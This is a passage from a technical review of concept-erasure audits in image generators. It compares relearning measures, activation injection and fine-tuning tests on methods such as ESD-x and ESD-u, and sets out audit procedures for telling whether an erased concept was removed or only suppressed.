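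Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery with a check for damage. Let $R_f$ be the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and let $R_r$ be 1 minus the loss of accuracy on the other classes. Their relearning score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

They then subtract the score of a network retrained without that class. This is the right correction, but they report the largest excess among the tested classes, which exaggerates small differences. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning recovered slightly less on average than retraining (32.0% against 32.7%), yet its largest excess was +0.18. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the average difference is zero.

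For image generators, Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared relearning with a retrained model. They used variational autoencoders, small generators that turn a random vector into a picture in one pass. They made one generator forget the digit 1 and another forget male faces, then fine-tuned each for 50 steps on 20 forgotten pictures. With $p^{(k)}$ as the share of generated pictures that show the forgotten class after $k$ steps, their measure is

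$$\Delta = \frac{\left|p^{(50)}_{\text{unlearned}} - p^{(0)}_{\text{unlearned}}\right|}{\left|p^{(50)}_{\text{retrained}} - p^{(0)}_{\text{retrained}}\right|}$$

A value above 1 means the unlearned model regained more than the retrained model learned. All the methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53 for male faces, which suggests suppression. For the digit, they scored between 0 and 0.32. The 0 came from gradient ascent, which had ruined the generator. With several other methods, the generator still produced good pictures, so general damage is less likely to explain their slow relearning.

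Mandal and Gottwald report only these ratios, but each one compares counts out of 128 pictures. The ratios match whole numbers of pictures only if the retrained model's share rose by about 87 percentage points for the digit and 55 for male faces. So after 50 steps, a generator that had never seen a 1 drew it in most of its pictures. Without this comparison, an erased model that did the same would have looked like a clear case of suppression. Each result comes from one run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

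Mandal and Gottwald did not run this comparison on their diffusion model because retraining it would have cost too much. George and Murata (2026), in *TILDE*, call a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard for text-to-image unlearning. With small diffusion models, an experimenter could afford several such references and copy Lee and colleagues' design. Starting from the original weights, they would minimise

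$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{never}}(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

on pictures with and without the concept, where $\epsilon_{\text{never}}$ is the never-trained model's prediction. This should produce a masked model with nearly the same samples as the never-trained one. Repeating the training from random weights would provide the control. Every measure could then be run on all three models.

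### ESD-x and ESD-u change places

Without such a test, it is hard to know which measure to trust when two disagree. Shi and colleagues used activation injection to restore cats in 74% of images after ESD-x but only 10% after ESD-u. Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on related images, and golf balls returned at checkpoint C1 after ESD-u but only at C4 after ESD-x. ESD-u therefore erases more deeply than ESD-x by the first measure and less deeply by the second.

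This is probably because each test repairs a different kind of damage. After ESD-x, the unedited layers can turn an injected cat signal into an image of a cat. ESD-u changes those layers, so the same signal may no longer produce one.

Fine-tuning on golf clubs and driving ranges trains the layers that ESD-u changed, so it can undo part of that edit. ESD-x leaves those layers unchanged but breaks the link between the words "golf ball" and the right signal. Captions about golf clubs restore that link only indirectly.

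Aladawi and colleagues' attempts to harden ESD-x against fine-tuning fit this account. They tried four projection strengths with two sets of related concepts, and golf balls returned at C4 every time. They attribute this to ESD-x leaving the visual knowledge in place, so that fine-tuning only has to restore the link from the text. If they are right, the model with the later revival point is the one that kept the visual knowledge. A revival point measures resistance to one kind of training, and it can be late even if the edit removed very little.

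The comparison is limited because Shi and colleagues tested cats and Aladawi and colleagues tested golf balls, with different detectors, thresholds and erased models. The injection result also varies by concept, since bicycles returned in 100% of images after both edits. An experimenter could check whether the reversal is real by erasing one object with both methods and running both tests with the same detector.

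### Van Gogh resists one test and fails another

Sparse injection restored Van Gogh's style in only 12% of images after ESD-x and in none after ESD-u. But when Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned an ESD-u model on related styles, his style returned at C6, and at its peak their classifier detected it in 71.4% of images. The injection result suggests removal, while the fine-tuning result suggests suppression.

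The injection result is the weaker evidence. The plain difference of means did restore Van Gogh's brushwork, so the sparse vector may have missed too much of his style. The fine-tuning result isn't conclusive either, because paintings in related styles could teach a model part of his style, and Aladawi and colleagues didn't compare their results with a model that had never been trained on his paintings.

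After ESD-x, related training did not revive the Van Gogh style, and sparse injection rarely did. A model that had never seen Van Gogh could show the same pattern, so an auditor who looked only at these scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the style had been removed. The location of the edit is better evidence against removal, since ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers.

### What a result supports

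In the following tables, a positive result is a sign that the concept is still in the model. A short weight distance or a small alignment gap counts as positive.

| Measure | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | activations, ideally from both models | low | the concept is readable at that layer | that probe finds no signal at that layer |
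| Activation injection | weights of both models | medium | later layers respond to the supplied signal | that vector does not work at those layers |
| Learned word | erased weights, pictures of the concept | medium | the model can assemble the concept from its features | that search found no suitable word |
| Fine-tuning on the concept | erased weights, pictures of the concept | high, with repeated runs | suppression, if relearning is much faster than for a never-trained model | the concept resists that training |
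| Fine-tuning on other images | erased weights, unrelated pictures | medium to high | the model very probably kept the concept | that training did not reach the concept |
| Weight distance or alignment gap | weights of both models | very low | the edit may be easy to reverse | the edit was large or well aimed |

| Measure | Main false alarm | Main miss | Control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | it detects the prompt's word or features of related concepts | the signal is nonlinear or in another layer | the same probe on a never-trained model |
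| Activation injection | the vector supplies the concept | the concept involves too many features for the vector | random vectors and vectors for other concepts |
| Learned word | the model combines old features into something new | the search fails even on an intact model | a new object, and a model known to hold the concept |
| Fine-tuning on the concept | the model learns the concept anew | damage or a blocked path slows training | a never-trained model, or several new objects |
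| Fine-tuning on other images | the pictures contain the concept or close relatives | the training leaves the blocked path alone | screened pictures, and a masked model that should revive |
| Weight distance or alignment gap | a never-trained model happens to lie close by | noise or rescaling moves the weights without removing anything | random noise of the same size |

Fine-tuning on unrelated images gives the most convincing positive result. Fine-tuning on the concept itself is better for comparing degrees of erasure, provided there is a reference. No single negative result in the first table establishes removal.

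### An audit with the original weights

An auditor with both models should start with tests that are easy to run and can determine whether the concept was removed or suppressed, and leave tests that need elaborate controls until later.

1. **Compare the files.** If the developer changed only the text encoder or added separate modules, restore the original parts and generate the concept. If it returns as before, the edit was suppression and the audit can stop. Otherwise, record which layers changed, because this determines where a probe or an injected vector can be informative.
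2. **Check ordinary behaviour.** Confirm that the original model draws the concept reliably, that the erased model doesn't, and that the erased model still draws other things well. An original model that rarely drew the concept gives the later tests little to detect.
3. **Fine-tune on unrelated images.** Remove pictures that show the concept, leave its name out of the captions, and save frequent checkpoints. Run the same training on a model with a known mask to make sure that it can revive something. If the concept returns in the erased model, there is strong evidence of suppression.
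4. **Change inputs and activations.** Learn a new word for the concept, and inject both a sparse vector and a difference of means. Teach the original model a new object in the same way as the new word, to see how much this search can produce without stored knowledge.
5. **Fine-tune on the concept.** Use several optimisers and learning rates and keep the lowest cost, as Lee and colleagues did. Compare it with a never-trained model if one exists. Otherwise, compare it with the cost of teaching new objects to both the original and the erased model.
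6. **Use probes and distances to explain the results.** A probe can show where the signal fades, and the weight differences can show where the edit was largest. Neither should overrule a successful revival.

If every test is negative, the auditor can report that the concept did not return under the listed conditions and amount of training. To call it removed, the auditor also needs similar scores from a reference model that was never trained on the concept.

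### An audit without the original weights

The auditor may be able to find the original model, because most erased research models are edits of a public generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and many methods leave most layers untouched. If those layers match a public file exactly, the auditor has almost certainly found the original and can follow the full procedure. Even without a match, removing any add-on modules and trying a standard text encoder of the same type is worthwhile.

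If the original model is unavailable, the auditor should start by fine-tuning on unrelated images, since this requires only the erased model. The auditor can then train a new word on photographs of the concept, and do the same for several objects too recent to be in the training data. The next step is to fine-tune on the concept, again using the recent objects for comparison. Suppose the model can generate churches again after 40 steps, but takes between 150 and 300 to learn each of five recently completed buildings of similar complexity. This would suggest that the model had kept much of what is required to generate churches. General damage should slow learning for all six, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

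Probes are weaker when the auditor doesn't have the original model. The auditor can train a probe on the erased model and compare the result with one from an untrained denoiser, but can't tell how much of the signal the edit removed. The auditor also can't measure weight distance or the alignment gap, or take vectors from the original. Dehghani and colleagues' audit needs neither the original model nor training pictures, but it retrains a classifier's final layer, and a denoiser has no classification layer.

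A negative result is also weaker evidence without the original model. The generator may never have drawn the concept well, in which case the concept's absence is not evidence about the erasure method. The auditor could ask the developer for images made before the edit, with their prompts and seeds. These would show whether there was anything to erase, but not whether the weights still hold the concept.
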